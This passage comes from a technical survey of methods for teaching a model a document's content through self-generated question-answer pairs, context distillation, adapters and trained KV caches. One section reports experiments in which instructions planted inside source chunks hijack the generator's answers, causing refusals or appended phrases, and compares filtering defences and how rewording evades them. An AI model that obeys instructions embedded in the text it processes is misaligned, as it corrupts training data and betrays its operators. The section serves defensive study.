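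Not all of the uncovered text needed a question. Because the judge chose the smallest possible passages, linking phrases count as uncovered even when the facts around them are covered. Coverage of 80% therefore doesn't mean a fifth of the facts are missing.

Different seeds also tended to cover the same passages. The average Jaccard overlap between the passages of two seeds was 0.55–0.68 on the self-study paper and about 0.39–0.46 on the two longer collections. Two seeds that each covered 60% of a text independently would overlap by 0.43 by chance. But five such seeds would together cover 99% of the text, compared with the 75.5–86.4% measured on the longer collections, so the actual seeds must be missing many of the same passages.

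A small calculation shows what uneven attention costs. If a generator spreads $m$ questions evenly at random over $n$ sentences, the expected share of sentences without a question is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{m}$$

If 400 questions are spread at random over 200 sentences, about 13.5% of the sentences, or 27, get no question. If half the questions go to 20 favoured sentences, the other 200 are spread over the remaining 180, and each of those has a $(1-1/180)^{200}$, or 32.8%, chance of being missed. That leaves about 59 sentences without a question, or 29.5% of the text. Getting back down to 27 would take about 680 questions. Going through the sentences in order and asking two questions about each would cover them all with the original 400.

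In this example, coverage would eventually reach 100% if the generator kept writing questions. The measured curves flatten well below 100%, so the generator seems to have almost no chance of asking about some passages.

### What attracts questions

Layout also influences which passages the questions draw on. Alimaskina and colleagues picked a short, inconspicuous paragraph in each chunk of the self-study paper and put the banner "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above it. The share of questions that drew on the paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although its content was the same. They tested only one text, but headings, bold type and lists also emphasize passages in ordinary documents.

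Leftover page markup had a much bigger effect. Software that converts web pages and PDFs to plain text often leaves fragments of code behind. Alimaskina and colleagues planted copies of one such fragment throughout each collection and tested six generators from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. With several seeds and generators, the fragment was the subject of 77–94% of the requests about the self-study paper, 55–85% of those about the patient records and 56–88% of those about the research papers. The question and structuring seeds were usually the most affected, and larger models were also affected.

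Overlapping chunks make the problem worse by showing the generator the same fragment repeatedly. With 30 copies of the fragment in a collection, over half of all chunks contained at least half a copy. This was a severe test, because the fragment combined markup, labelled fields, invented identifiers, figures and repeated names, which are nearly all the things the generator tends to ask about. A stray tag would probably do less damage, and removing markup before splitting the text into chunks is an obvious first step.

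Useful tables can get too little coverage in the training data. Hardalov and colleagues examined the training examples for a Lockheed Martin report. The report's text mentions a $264 million fall in operating profit, and 80 of the 92 examples included this number. The net sales figures in the table appeared in only 3–5% of the examples, and the trained model failed all four test questions that depended on them.

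This is compatible with the finding that tables attract questions, because a generator can ask about a table and still ignore most of its cells. Wang and colleagues saw this when they inspected 200 facts that a generator had left out. The generator might ask about an award in general, for instance, but skip the individual winners and years. It also tended to omit people and places that an article mentions only in passing, and to reduce exact dates to years.

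### Fixing the target in advance

The most direct remedy is to stop letting the generator choose what to ask about. Alimaskina and colleagues compared two changes to self-study on the texts with planted markup. The first had the generator write four questions per call, each about a different aspect of the chunk. The second gave it a specific sentence to ask about, with the preceding text as background. The table shows the share of questions about the markup, averaged over the six generators.

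| Method | Self-study paper | Patient records | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question per call, free choice | 85.3% | 52.6% | 61.8% |
| Four different questions per call | 75.4% | 32.1% | 42.8% |
| One question per fixed sentence | 52.9% | 17.4% | 17.5% |

Fixed sentences worked much better on average. With Llama3.1-8B, however, they did slightly worse than four questions per call on two of the three collections. Even with fixed sentences, about half the questions on the self-study paper concerned the markup. A fixed sentence doesn't help if it is itself junk, which is another reason to clean the text first.

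The training experiments by Wang and colleagues come closer to testing whether a way of choosing questions teaches a model more, rather than only whether it avoids a planted distraction. They split 6.7 million Wikipedia articles into 313 million facts, using separate extraction prompts for tables, lists, numbers and prose. For each question, the generator received a fact whose value had to be the answer, so the answer was fixed before the question was written, as in *PAQ*. The generator also wrote summaries, paraphrases and continuations built around the facts.

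The text generated with *AFCS* contained 85.1% of a sample of facts from the articles, compared with 73.0% for WRAP and 77.0% for Nemotron-CC, two established methods that give the generator a passage and let it choose what to include. The gap was widest for articles with at least 100 facts, at 82.5% for *AFCS*, 61.2% for WRAP and 66.5% for Nemotron-CC. The sampled facts had the same format as the ones *AFCS* extracts, which may have favoured *AFCS* somewhat.

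Wang and colleagues then continued pretraining OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. They tested it on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of which are obscure. The model scored 23.1% before this training, 27.4% after training on text generated from whole chunks, and 29.8% after training on text generated from single facts. With text generated from single facts, it scored nearly 6 points higher than with WRAP on subjects whose pages had under 1,000 views a month, but only about 1 point higher on those with over 10,000. This is encouraging for private documents, whose facts are at least as obscure.

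They also tested whether it is better to ask about more facts or to ask more about each one, using only question-answer pairs and the same amount of training:

| Pairs | PopQA score |
|---|---|
| All facts, several questions each | 27.0% |
| All facts, one question each | 25.7% |
| Half the facts, more questions each | 24.8% |

The differences are small, but they suggest covering every fact before adding more questions. A Qwen model wrote these question-answer pairs for OLMo, so they were not self-generated, and a model adapted to one manual might respond differently.

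An extracted list of facts also has gaps. In a check of 500 articles, the extraction found 87.6% of the facts. It found 82.4% of the facts in lists and tables, while a single prompt that ignored the layout found 48.7%. A fact that the extraction misses gets no question, so the right extraction prompts matter most for texts full of tables.

### Questions that join two facts

Questions about single sentences miss the connections between sentences. The ferry notice says in one sentence that the line stayed busy to the end, and in another that it closed because of silt. A question about each sentence would cover both facts, but the model might never train on the conclusion that the line closed despite having plenty of passengers.

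Cho and colleagues add two kinds of question that cover more than a single passage. For the first, they give the generator several neighbouring passages and instruct it to write questions that can't be answered from any one of them. For the second, they give it the whole document and ask for questions about its aim or main findings. They aimed for 2,400 questions on single passages, 1,200 across passages and 450 on the whole document. After filtering, about two thirds of the remaining question-answer pairs were about single passages.

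A list of facts offers more control. *IRB* (2026), a method for building tests of factual accuracy, turns facts into a graph of names and relations, hides parts of it and writes the question step by step. The developer can therefore set how many facts a question joins. Done by hand for the ferry notice, the procedure looks like this:

1. Choose two facts that share a name. Marta Velling founded the Orrin Sound Line, and the Orrin Sound Line closed because of silt.
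2. Hide the shared name and use the first fact to describe it: "the ferry service that Marta Velling founded".
3. Ask for the second fact: "Why did the ferry service that Marta Velling founded close?"

Hiding the name is essential. "Why did the Orrin Sound Line, founded by Marta Velling, close?" mentions both facts but needs only one of them. Other pairs of facts produce questions such as these:

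| Facts joined | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Route and largest ship | What was the largest ship on the ferry line between Haverness and Skell? | The *Grey Petrel*. |
| Founder and opening year | When did the first boat of Marta Velling's ferry line sail? | In 1911. |
| Passenger numbers and closure | Did the Orrin Sound Line close for lack of passengers? | No. It stayed busy to the end, but silt filled the harbour at Skell and the owners could not pay for dredging. |

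The last question combines facts by comparing them instead of hiding a name. Its answer also corrects a guess that a model without the notice might well make.

Asking about every combination of facts is possible only for short texts. The five main facts about the ferry form 10 pairs, but 200 facts form 19,900. Most of those pairs combine unrelated facts, so the generator can skip any pair that doesn't share a name or subject. Of the remaining pairs, those with facts from distant parts of a document should come first, because the two facts never appear in the same chunk and chunk-by-chunk generation cannot connect them.

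## Writing and checking the answers

The generator needs the chunk in its prompt when it writes the answers. If it answers from memory, it might write that the Orrin Sound Line closed because of a new bridge, and training would teach that false explanation as readily as the true one.

Errors that a model makes when writing from memory are harder to spot when the subject is real. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, give an example that Qwen3-4B wrote without a source. The question asks which type of nerve fibre is involved in a patient's sharp pain. The model gave C fibres as the answer, although it wrote in its explanation that these carry slow, dull pain. The correct type, A-delta, isn't among the options.

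Pairs written from a text aren't always useful, however. Li and colleagues also trained models on material generated from short dictionary definitions. These models averaged 46–50% on five medical tests, while models trained on pairs written from memory averaged 54–64%. The tests measure general medical reasoning, and definitions contain little of it, so the result is weak evidence about teaching a particular document. It does suggest that brief, literal answers make poor training material.

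### What the answer should contain

Two pairs about the same fact can differ a great deal in what they teach:

| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | Why did it close? | Silt. |
| Named and explained | Why did the Orrin Sound Line, the ferry between Haverness and Skell, close? | The Orrin Sound Line stayed busy to the end, so a lack of passengers was not the reason. Silt filled the harbour at Skell, and the owners could not pay for dredging. |

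The bare pair trains the model on only one or two tokens, which it can learn to produce without connecting them to the ferry line. The longer answer also trains it on the harbour, the dredging and the link between them.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, tested this on QuaLITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. A model first wrote questions with short answers, and a second pass wrote a response with a brief explanation to each question. For the same number of tokens, training Llama-3.1-8B on the explained responses worked better than training it on any of three kinds of generated document. Training on the short answers gave poor accuracy, though Han and colleagues report no score for it. In the test, they also told the model to explain itself before choosing an option, which favours a model trained on explanations.

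Explanations may matter less for simple recall. In *Knowledge-Instruct*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025) extracted facts from documents, paraphrased them and attached each version to a generic request, such as "Tell me a fact about" the company in question. Each answer only stated the fact. On questions about 23 invented companies, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.8% after this training and 4.2% after continued pretraining on the documents. A full sentence that names its subject can evidently teach a fact, even if a one-word answer does not.

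Writing an explanation also gives the generator more chances to make mistakes. The notice doesn't state why the owners couldn't afford dredging. If the generator attributes this to falling ticket sales, the model learns an invented cause along with the real one.

Each question-answer pair should also include the document's title, author, company or date. Han and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that leaving out such metadata lowered accuracy, though they give no figures. Without it, in an archive of four hundred ferry notices, the question "What was the largest ship?" would appear with four hundred different answers, and the model could not tell which notice each answer came from.

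Eyuboglu et al. and Hardalov et al. prompt the generator to include names, titles, dates and other identifying details in its questions. Ovadia et al. use a separate step, in which a model rewrites every extracted fact to name its subject. The separate step makes omissions easier to find, since a program can search each fact for the name.

### How strong the generator has to be

Han and colleagues compared generators with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Writing the answers with the larger one improved the results of training on QA pairs by only 0.1% at 88 million tokens. For generated documents, the average gain was 4.5%. The smaller model wrote the questions in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether a stronger model would ask better questions.

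The small gain makes sense if the answer is already in the text and an 8-billion-weight model can find it. Below that size, the generator seems to matter more. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on unfiltered pairs from three generators and scored it by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 1. It scored 0.523 with a 1.7-billion-weight generator, 0.558 with a 4-billion one and 0.573 with an 8-billion one. The two studies used different models and tests, but together they suggest that the benefit of a larger generator levels off at around 8 billion weights.

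The model being trained can also write its own answers. The training data then follows the model's own wording, so training has less to change besides the facts. Hardalov and colleagues used a larger model only to write the questions and had Qwen3-8B, the model they were training, write the answers.

### How often the chunk fails to support a question

Even when a generator is given the chunk, it sometimes writes requests about things that are not in it. Alimaskina and colleagues had a judge model check the requests from self-study against their chunks. They counted a request as unsupported if the judge found nothing in the chunk that the request could refer to. They counted it as unfilled if the generator had copied an example from its instructions without filling in the blanks, such as the name of a section.

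| Collection | Unsupported, Qwen3-4B | Unsupported, Qwen3-32B | Unfilled, Qwen3-4B | Unfilled, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-study paper | 13.3% | 11.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Patient records | 10.2% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Research papers | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The larger model eliminated the unfilled requests, which a program could also find by searching for leftover blanks. Its effect on unsupported requests was less consistent. The rates vary widely between collections, so an operator should check a sample from their own documents before relying on them.

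When the text doesn't support a question, the generator may answer from memory. The notice gives no passenger numbers, so a generator asked how many people the Orrin Sound Line carried in 1920 must either decline or invent a number. The table doesn't show how many answers were wrong, because the judge looked only at the questions, and even a supported question can get a wrong answer.

### Checking the answers

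A thorough check has four steps, and most projects use only some of them:

1. Quote. The generator copies out the passage that supports its answer, and a program confirms that the passage occurs word for word in the chunk.
2. Answer again. A model receives the question and the source text without the first answer. A program or another model compares the two answers.
3. Judge. A second model splits the answer into separate claims and compares each one with the chunk.
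4. Discard or repair. Pairs that fail are deleted, or the generator tries again.

The first step catches invented evidence, but a real quotation may not support the answer. For example, "The line stayed busy to the end" is in the notice, so it would pass the search even if the generator attached it to the claim about a bridge.

The checking step can be very simple. In *Accurate RAG*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) have a model answer each question again from its chunk and remove the questions that get no answer. This finds unanswerable questions but not wrong answers, because finding those requires comparing the new answer with the original.

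In *PAQ*, Lewis and colleagues tested two versions of that comparison on 58 million generated questions. In the local version, the second model saw the passage the question came from. In the global version, it had to search Wikipedia for the answer. The table shows how well a system then answered real search queries by looking up the most similar generated question.

| Filter | Questions kept | Correct answers |
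|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 million | 30.6% |
| Local | 31.7 million | 34.9% |
| Global | 14.1 million | 44.3% |

Only the global filter removes questions such as "Why did it close?" A second model can answer such questions when it is shown the notice, but not when it has to search a whole archive.

The filter also rejects some good pairs and keeps some bad ones. The model it uses could answer only 46.1% of the real search queries in Natural Questions, so it must have rejected many valid pairs that were too hard for it. Lewis and colleagues inspected 50 questions that passed the filter and found that 16% confused the meaning of the passage. One question was how many jerseys the basketball player Mitch Richmond had, and its answer was 2, the number on his jersey.

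Such errors survive because both models make the same mistake. A generator asked what year Marta Velling founded the Orrin Sound Line will probably answer 1911 every time. But the notice gives 1911 only as the year of the first sailing, and Velling may have founded the line earlier.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, errors are independent, and two wrong answers to the same question match a fifth of the time. Keeping only matching answers leaves

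$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.25\%$$

of the surviving pairs wrong. Now suppose half of the errors come from questions that every model misreads in the same way. About 5.6% of the surviving pairs are then wrong, and asking a third or fourth time barely helps. Li and colleagues warn of the same problem when a model votes on its own answers from memory, since a gap in its knowledge can lead every attempt to the same wrong answer.

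Another check directly targets answers from memory. *ScIRGen* (2025), a method for generating questions about scientific documents, compares the probability a model assigns to an answer with and without the document. The notice should make "silt" much more probable and "a new bridge" less so. On 100 expert-rated examples, this filter raised accuracy by almost 10 points and reached a precision of 95%. It would not catch the wrong founding year, because the notice makes that answer more probable too.

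### What a judge model adds

A judge model can assess explanations, which are hard to compare by matching text. Some projects have the judge give only an overall score. Patel and colleagues, for example, used a 3.8-billion-parameter judge to rate each question-answer pair from 1 to 5 and kept those that scored at least 4.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how reliably judges check answers against a source. On 3,507 labelled conversational replies, a 35-billion-parameter judge accepted 64.2% of the replies that were faithful to their source, and 58.8% of the replies it accepted were faithful. Scoring against a checklist raised the share of accepted replies that were faithful to 69.5%. A judge that rated general quality without seeing the source accepted only 14.0% of the faithful replies, so a quality score can't replace checking the facts.

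They also planted errors in generated pairs. For pairs from the 8-billion-parameter generator, the checks rejected 89.9% of the answers that contradicted the source and 78.4% of those that drew on the model's own knowledge. For the 4-billion-parameter generator, the rates were 83.1% and 49.5%. A plausible addition is harder to reject than a contradiction, probably because nothing in the chunk conflicts with it.

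Small models have particular trouble judging answers. Li and colleagues tried using one to find contradictions between finished question-answer pairs and medical definitions. Models trained on the resulting pairs averaged 64.5% on the medical tests, compared with 68.1% when the generator had the definitions in its prompt. This evidence is indirect because exam scores don't count errors in the pairs, but it favours giving the generator the source over correcting answers it wrote from memory.

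Discarding the only pair that covers a fact can keep the trained model from learning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had the generator retry failed answers at different temperatures, which control how random its word choices are, or with a stricter instruction to use only the source. They also had it rewrite answers that failed on general quality. These repairs increased the number of accepted pairs from 14,047 to 19,940.

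Filtering made little difference to the trained models. It raised ROUGE-L from 0.523 to 0.539 with the 1.7-billion-parameter generator, and only from 0.573 to 0.576 with the 8-billion-parameter one. The gain was large in *PAQ*, where the system returned stored answers directly, so every wrong pair could become a wrong reply. ROUGE-L is also poor at detecting factual errors, because an answer with one wrong year still shares most of its words with the reference.

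### Documents that contain instructions

Some documents contain text that reads like an instruction to a language model. An attacker may have planted it, or it may be an ordinary part of the document, such as a policy for a company's chatbot or standard wording for refusing requests. The generator should treat this text as content to answer questions about, but it often follows the instruction instead, and the distorted answer becomes training data.

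Alimaskina and colleagues inserted 17 kinds of instruction into the middle of chunks and had six models answer questions about those chunks. On average, 87.7% of the answers followed the inserted instruction. Some instructions made the models refuse to answer, while others made them add a fixed phrase to an otherwise normal answer, which is harder to notice in a large dataset.

When the question asked for a summary and the inserted text forbade summaries, larger models followed the inserted text more often: Qwen3-1.7B did so 26% of the time, Qwen3-4B 74% and Qwen3-32B 95%. The smallest model seems to have followed it less often mainly because it was worse at carrying out the competing instruction.

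The researchers then tested three ways of removing such text before either the question writer or the answer writer received the chunk:

| Defence | Answers that followed the instruction | Clean text kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 100% |
| Keywords and text patterns | 12.6% | 100.0% |
| Trained classifier | 22.0% | 93.0% |
| Language model as detector | 66.3% | 98.4% |

The keyword filter splits a chunk into sentences and paragraphs and deletes those that match a list of typical phrases and patterns. It did worst on instructions spread over several lines, some of which matched nothing on the list. An attacker who knows the list could also reword an instruction to avoid a match. If the source text is a manual for writing chatbot instructions, the filter may delete content the model is supposed to learn.

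Alimaskina and colleagues measured how often bad pairs arise, but not how much they change a trained model, because they did not train models on the distorted answers. Answering each question again is a weak safeguard here, because a second model that reads the same chunk will often follow the same instruction and give a matching answer. The text therefore needs cleaning before any questions are written.

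## Training on the pairs and choosing where the content is kept

Once the pairs are ready, an operator chooses what the model should learn to match and which parameters to train. The usual target is the written answer, but the token probabilities it was sampled from carry more information. The content can be stored in the model's own weights, an adapter or a trained KV cache.

### Two training objectives

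The standard objective is the loss from the five-step procedure, known as cross-entropy, here averaged over the $n$ tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(a_j \mid Q, a_{<j})$$

The symbol $\theta$ can also stand for the entries of an adapter or a cache. The loss reaches zero only when the model assigns probability 1 to every token of the written answer.

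*Context distillation* uses two versions of the model. The *teacher* is the original model with the chunk $K$ in its prompt. The *student* is the model in training, which reads the same question and answer without the chunk. At each position, both compute a probability for every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$, and training reduces the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{v \in V} p_{\theta_0}(v \mid K, Q, a_{<j})\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(v \mid K, Q, a_{<j})}{p_\theta(v \mid Q, a_{<j})}$$

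The original weights $\theta_0$ stay fixed. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the student assigns little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. If the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, their predictions initially differ only because the teacher has the chunk in its context, so training the student to match the teacher moves the chunk's effect on the answers into $\theta$.

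### What one token conveys

Suppose the answer to "Why did the Orrin Sound Line close?" is "The line closed because silt filled the harbour", and the model is being trained to predict the word after "because". The probabilities below are invented. For simplicity, each word is one token and only four words are possible.

| Next word | How the answer might go on | Teacher | Student | Push from cross-entropy | Push from distillation |
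|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| silt | silt filled the harbour | 0.60 | 0.01 | +0.99 | +0.59 |
| the | the harbour silted up | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| its | its harbour became too shallow | 0.08 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| a | a new bridge opened | 0.02 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.58 |

A model computes a raw score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities. The last two columns show how strongly, and in which direction, each loss pushes those scores. The push equals the target probability minus the student's current probability. For cross-entropy, the target is 1 for "silt" and 0 for everything else. For distillation, the targets are the teacher's probabilities.

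Both losses lower the probability of "a", the start of the false explanation. Cross-entropy also lowers the probability of "the", although it begins an equally correct answer, and continues until "silt" has all the probability. Distillation raises the probability of "the" slightly and stops when "silt" reaches 0.60. The written answer alone doesn't show that "the" would have been acceptable and "a" would not.

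Cross-entropy could convey the same information as distillation, but it would have to average over many answers, while distillation gets that average from one. If the teacher reached this point a thousand times, about 600 of its answers would continue with "silt" and 300 with "the", and the average gradient would equal that of distillation. This holds in general because the KL divergence is the cross-entropy averaged over the teacher's choices, minus a term that does not depend on $\theta$.

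Many tokens are equally predictable with or without the chunk, such as "Line" after "Orrin Sound" when the question has just used the full name. The student's prediction for these tokens already matches the teacher's, so distillation doesn't change it, while cross-entropy keeps pushing the token's probability towards 1. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, argue that such needless changes make training less efficient and cause the model to forget more of what it knew.

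Distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, so it cannot use a teacher that returns only text. The teacher and student must also share a vocabulary. Each training step takes an extra run of the teacher, unless the operator saves the probabilities when the teacher writes the answers.

### Distillation with adapters

Kujanpää and colleagues compared the two objectives on four collections of about 200 documents each. Llama-3-8B wrote and answered questions about the documents without access to the test, producing 30 training questions for every test question. They then trained a copy of the model with a LoRA adapter on the pairs. The table shows the share of correct answers.

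| Method | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, closed-book | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 69.8% |
| Distillation, closed-book | 86.1% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 79.5% |
| RAG, no training | 86.3% | 95.6% | 96.3% | 78.6% |

Distillation scored 5 to 10 points higher than cross-entropy and came close to retrieval, which put seven documents in the prompt. Cross-entropy needed about ten times as many training questions to match distillation's result with 20 per test question. The test was fairly easy in one respect. The collections contained only the documents that the test questions were about, so the training questions covered the relevant material densely.

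Distillation also did less damage to general knowledge than cross-entropy training. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the original model averaged 38.3%. The average fell to 31.9% after cross-entropy training and 34.0% after distillation. When general requests made up half of each distillation batch, it fell only to 37.2%.

A stronger teacher did not reliably improve accuracy. When Llama-3-70B wrote the answers and supplied the probabilities, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.0% on the Amazon reviews but rose from 79.5% to 82.0% on Reddit. Kujanpää and colleagues suggest that the student spends part of its training imitating the larger model's style. Only the smallest student, with 3 billion weights, improved on all four collections when a larger model wrote its answers.

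Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025), in *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, used longer texts and trained a separate adapter for each document. Their loss also compares the two models' hidden states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{deep}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}} + \sum_{l}\frac{\lVert h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\rVert_1}{\lVert h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}\rVert_1}$$

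where $h^l$ stands for the hidden states at layer $l$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The division keeps layers with large values from dominating. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on QuALITY, where guessing scores 25%.

| Training of the adapter | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8% |
| Next-token prediction on the story | 27.0% |
| Distillation on passages of the story | 31.1% |
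| Distillation on QA pairs | 37.3% |
| Distillation on QA pairs and summaries | 39.0% |
| None, with the story in the prompt | 46.0% |

The objective and the training text both matter. On one set of pairs written by GPT-4o, next-token prediction reached 33.1% and distillation reached 39.2%. Matching hidden states contributed less. In a smaller test on another set of stories, it raised ROUGE-L from 21.7 to 23.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Kujanpää and colleagues briefly tried something similar and decided that matching the output probabilities was enough.

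The adapters had stored more than their low closed-book scores suggest. Caccia and colleagues trained a second adapter to answer questions about other stories. It scored 39.3% on the test stories by itself and 59.1% when combined with the adapters trained on each story's pairs and summaries, far above either alone. The story adapters evidently held facts that the model could not use in this multiple-choice format without practice, much like the models that could recite articles about films but not answer questions about them.

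### Whose answers the student trains on

In all these experiments, the teacher wrote the answers before training began, with the text in view. The student therefore practises continuing good answers. When it answers closed-book, it has to continue its own words instead, and these may begin with a phrase that rarely appears in the teacher's answers, such as "The line closed because a".

Alternatively, the student can answer without the chunk during training, while the teacher, with the chunk, computes its probabilities at every token of that answer. After "because a", the teacher might give most of its probability to "build-up", as in "a build-up of silt", so the student would be trained to recover from a bad start. This only works with distillation, because cross-entropy on the student's own answer would train it to repeat its mistakes. It also takes more compute, because the student changes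 during training and has to keep writing new answers.

Kujanpää and colleagues got some of the same benefit with less computation. They kept the teacher's answers but sampled them at a temperature of 1.5, which sometimes corrupts a passage. The corrupted words are harmless as inputs because the targets still come from the teacher's probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased distillation's average over the four collections from 87.3% to 88.4% but lowered cross-entropy's from 80.7% to 78.3%. They liken the effect to DAgger, an older algorithm that trains a learner on an expert's corrections in situations that the learner's own actions lead to.

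### Weights, adapters and caches

The same pairs and loss can train different sets of numbers. The sizes below are approximate and assume a model with 8 billion weights and 16 bits per number.

| What training changes | Storage for each text | At question time |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 16 GB, a complete new model | Always active |
| LoRA adapter on every large matrix | 85 MB at rank 16, 5.4 GB at rank 1,024 | Removable |
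| KV cache | 150 MB per 1,000 trained positions | Removable, takes up memory like a prompt |

Full fine-tuning has the most room for new content, but it can also change anything the model already knows. It makes most sense for a large collection that should stay in the model permanently. Experiments on single texts have mostly used adapters and caches, so it is unclear how much more full fine-tuning would store.

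Kujanpää and colleagues used rank 1,024 for the 8-billion-weight model so that capacity would not limit the results. At that rank, adapters on all the large matrices have about 2.7 billion weights in total, a third as many as the model itself.

A trained KV cache is not part of the model's weights. Training adjusts only $p$ key vectors $z^k_j$ and value vectors $z^v_j$ in each layer. The layer then attends to them alongside the keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ of the user's question:

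$$y_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{p} e^{q_i\cdot z^k_j/\sqrt d}\,z^v_j + \sum_{j\le i} e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}\,v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{p} e^{q_i\cdot z^k_j/\sqrt d} + \sum_{j\le i} e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}$$

The ordinary cache for a 100,000-token text has 100,000 positions in each layer. A trained cache might have 2,000, and its vectors need not correspond to actual words.

The comparison includes the cache because it replaces a LoRA adapter in an otherwise identical procedure, and because much of the best evidence on self-generated pairs and distillation comes from experiments with caches.

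### What Cartridges found

Eyuboglu and colleagues first used next-token prediction to train a cache on the raw text of a company's annual report. The cache let the model reproduce the report almost perfectly and took up 107 times less memory than the report's ordinary KV cache. But the model did poorly on other requests, such as combining information from different sections or calculating with the report's figures. Training a model's weights on raw text leads to the same failure, so the failure comes from the training and not from where the content is kept.

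They then switched to self-study, training the cache by context distillation on questions and answers the model had written itself. Averaged over their benchmarks, these caches matched the quality of having the text in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory. A server could also produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second when many users were asking about different texts.

The saving was up to 10-fold on the patient records of LongHealth and up to 100-fold on the research papers of QASPER. Methods that shrink the ordinary cache without training lost quality even when they only halved it.

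The cache could also hold a text that was too long for the prompt. For the translation test MTOB, a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a window of 128,000 tokens had to learn from a textbook of 484,000 tokens. With the trained cache, it scored 11.0 points higher on chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in the prompt. The cache also did as well as a prompt containing a 60,000-token version of the book, from which people had removed everything irrelevant to translation.

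Distillation accounted for part of this success. On the same self-generated conversations, accuracy on LongHealth was 51.3% with distillation and 47.6% with next-token prediction. Distillation also raised the MTOB score by more than 8 points, from 24.9. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that scores were still rising with more training, so next-token prediction might eventually catch up with more compute.

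The starting values of the cache mattered even more than the objective. Accuracy on LongHealth was 29.9% with random vectors, 51.3% with the keys and values of an unrelated text, and 55.3% with those of the first $p$ tokens of the records. The first position also had to stay fixed, because training it made some runs unstable. Models use that position as an "attention sink", a place for attention that is not needed elsewhere.

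Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on the same conversations and compared them with caches of equal size. At about 0.6 GB, the cache scored 4.5 points higher than the adapter on MTOB. On LongHealth, the best cache reached 55.6%, and the best adapter, which took up 0.26 GB, reached 47.25%. Larger adapters did worse, and one of 0.96 GB scored 41.3%.

On unrelated questions from MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, the model scored 45.3% with the largest adapter and 54.3% with a cache of about the same size. Nobody has explained the difference. Eyuboglu and colleagues suspect that the loss of general ability also lowered the large adapters' scores on LongHealth, whose multiple-choice questions require reasoning and look quite different from the training conversations.

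These results favour caches, but adapters can still be a reasonable choice. Kujanpää and colleagues found that accuracy on plain factual questions resembling the training pairs rose steadily with adapter rank. A large adapter may therefore be fine for looking up facts in a manual but worse for reasoning about a long case history.

Training a cache costs far more than reading the text once. For the 8-billion-weight model, it took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips.

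### One cache per document

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained caches for single annual reports and then joined them in pairs without further training. With a joined pair, the model could answer questions that needed both reports, and it did better than with one cache alone.

This does not extend to large numbers of caches. Hardalov and colleagues trained a separate cache for each of 20 patient records in LongHealth, using Qwen3-8B. With only the right patient's cache loaded, the model answered 73.6% of the questions correctly. With all 20 loaded, it answered 26.0%, below the 37.5% it scored with no records. This may be because every loaded position adds to the denominator in the attention formula, so irrelevant caches reduce the relevant one's share of attention, and nothing in the separate training kept their own share small.

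The remedy was to train the caches together. In a quarter of the training examples, the model had other patients' caches loaded besides the right one, while the teacher had only the relevant text. Accuracy rose to 79.0% with only the right cache loaded and 77.8% with all 20. The number of extra caches in training had to match the number in use. When at most ten were loaded during training, accuracy with all 20 was 56.4%.

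A single cache shared by all the records scored 72.6% with 28,672 positions, while the 20 jointly trained caches, all loaded at once, scored 77.8% with fewer than 12,000 positions in total. Separate caches also let an operator replace one document without retraining the rest.

How far a cache can shrink depends on how much exact detail the text contains. In the next table, only the right document's cache is loaded, and "2×" means the cache has half as many positions as the text has tokens.

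| Documents | Text in the prompt | 2× | 20× | 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 87.4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| Company reports with tables | 66.8 | 62.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 |
| IT support notes | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.7 |

Accuracy doesn't drop when the support notes are compressed to a hundredth of their length, but it drops for the company reports even at half. On the patient records, the score never reaches what the model gets with the text in its prompt, unlike in the earlier LongHealth results. The two studies used different models, and Qwen3-8B's prompt score is harder to match because it answers questions about the records very well when they are in its prompt.

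### Harm to unrelated questions

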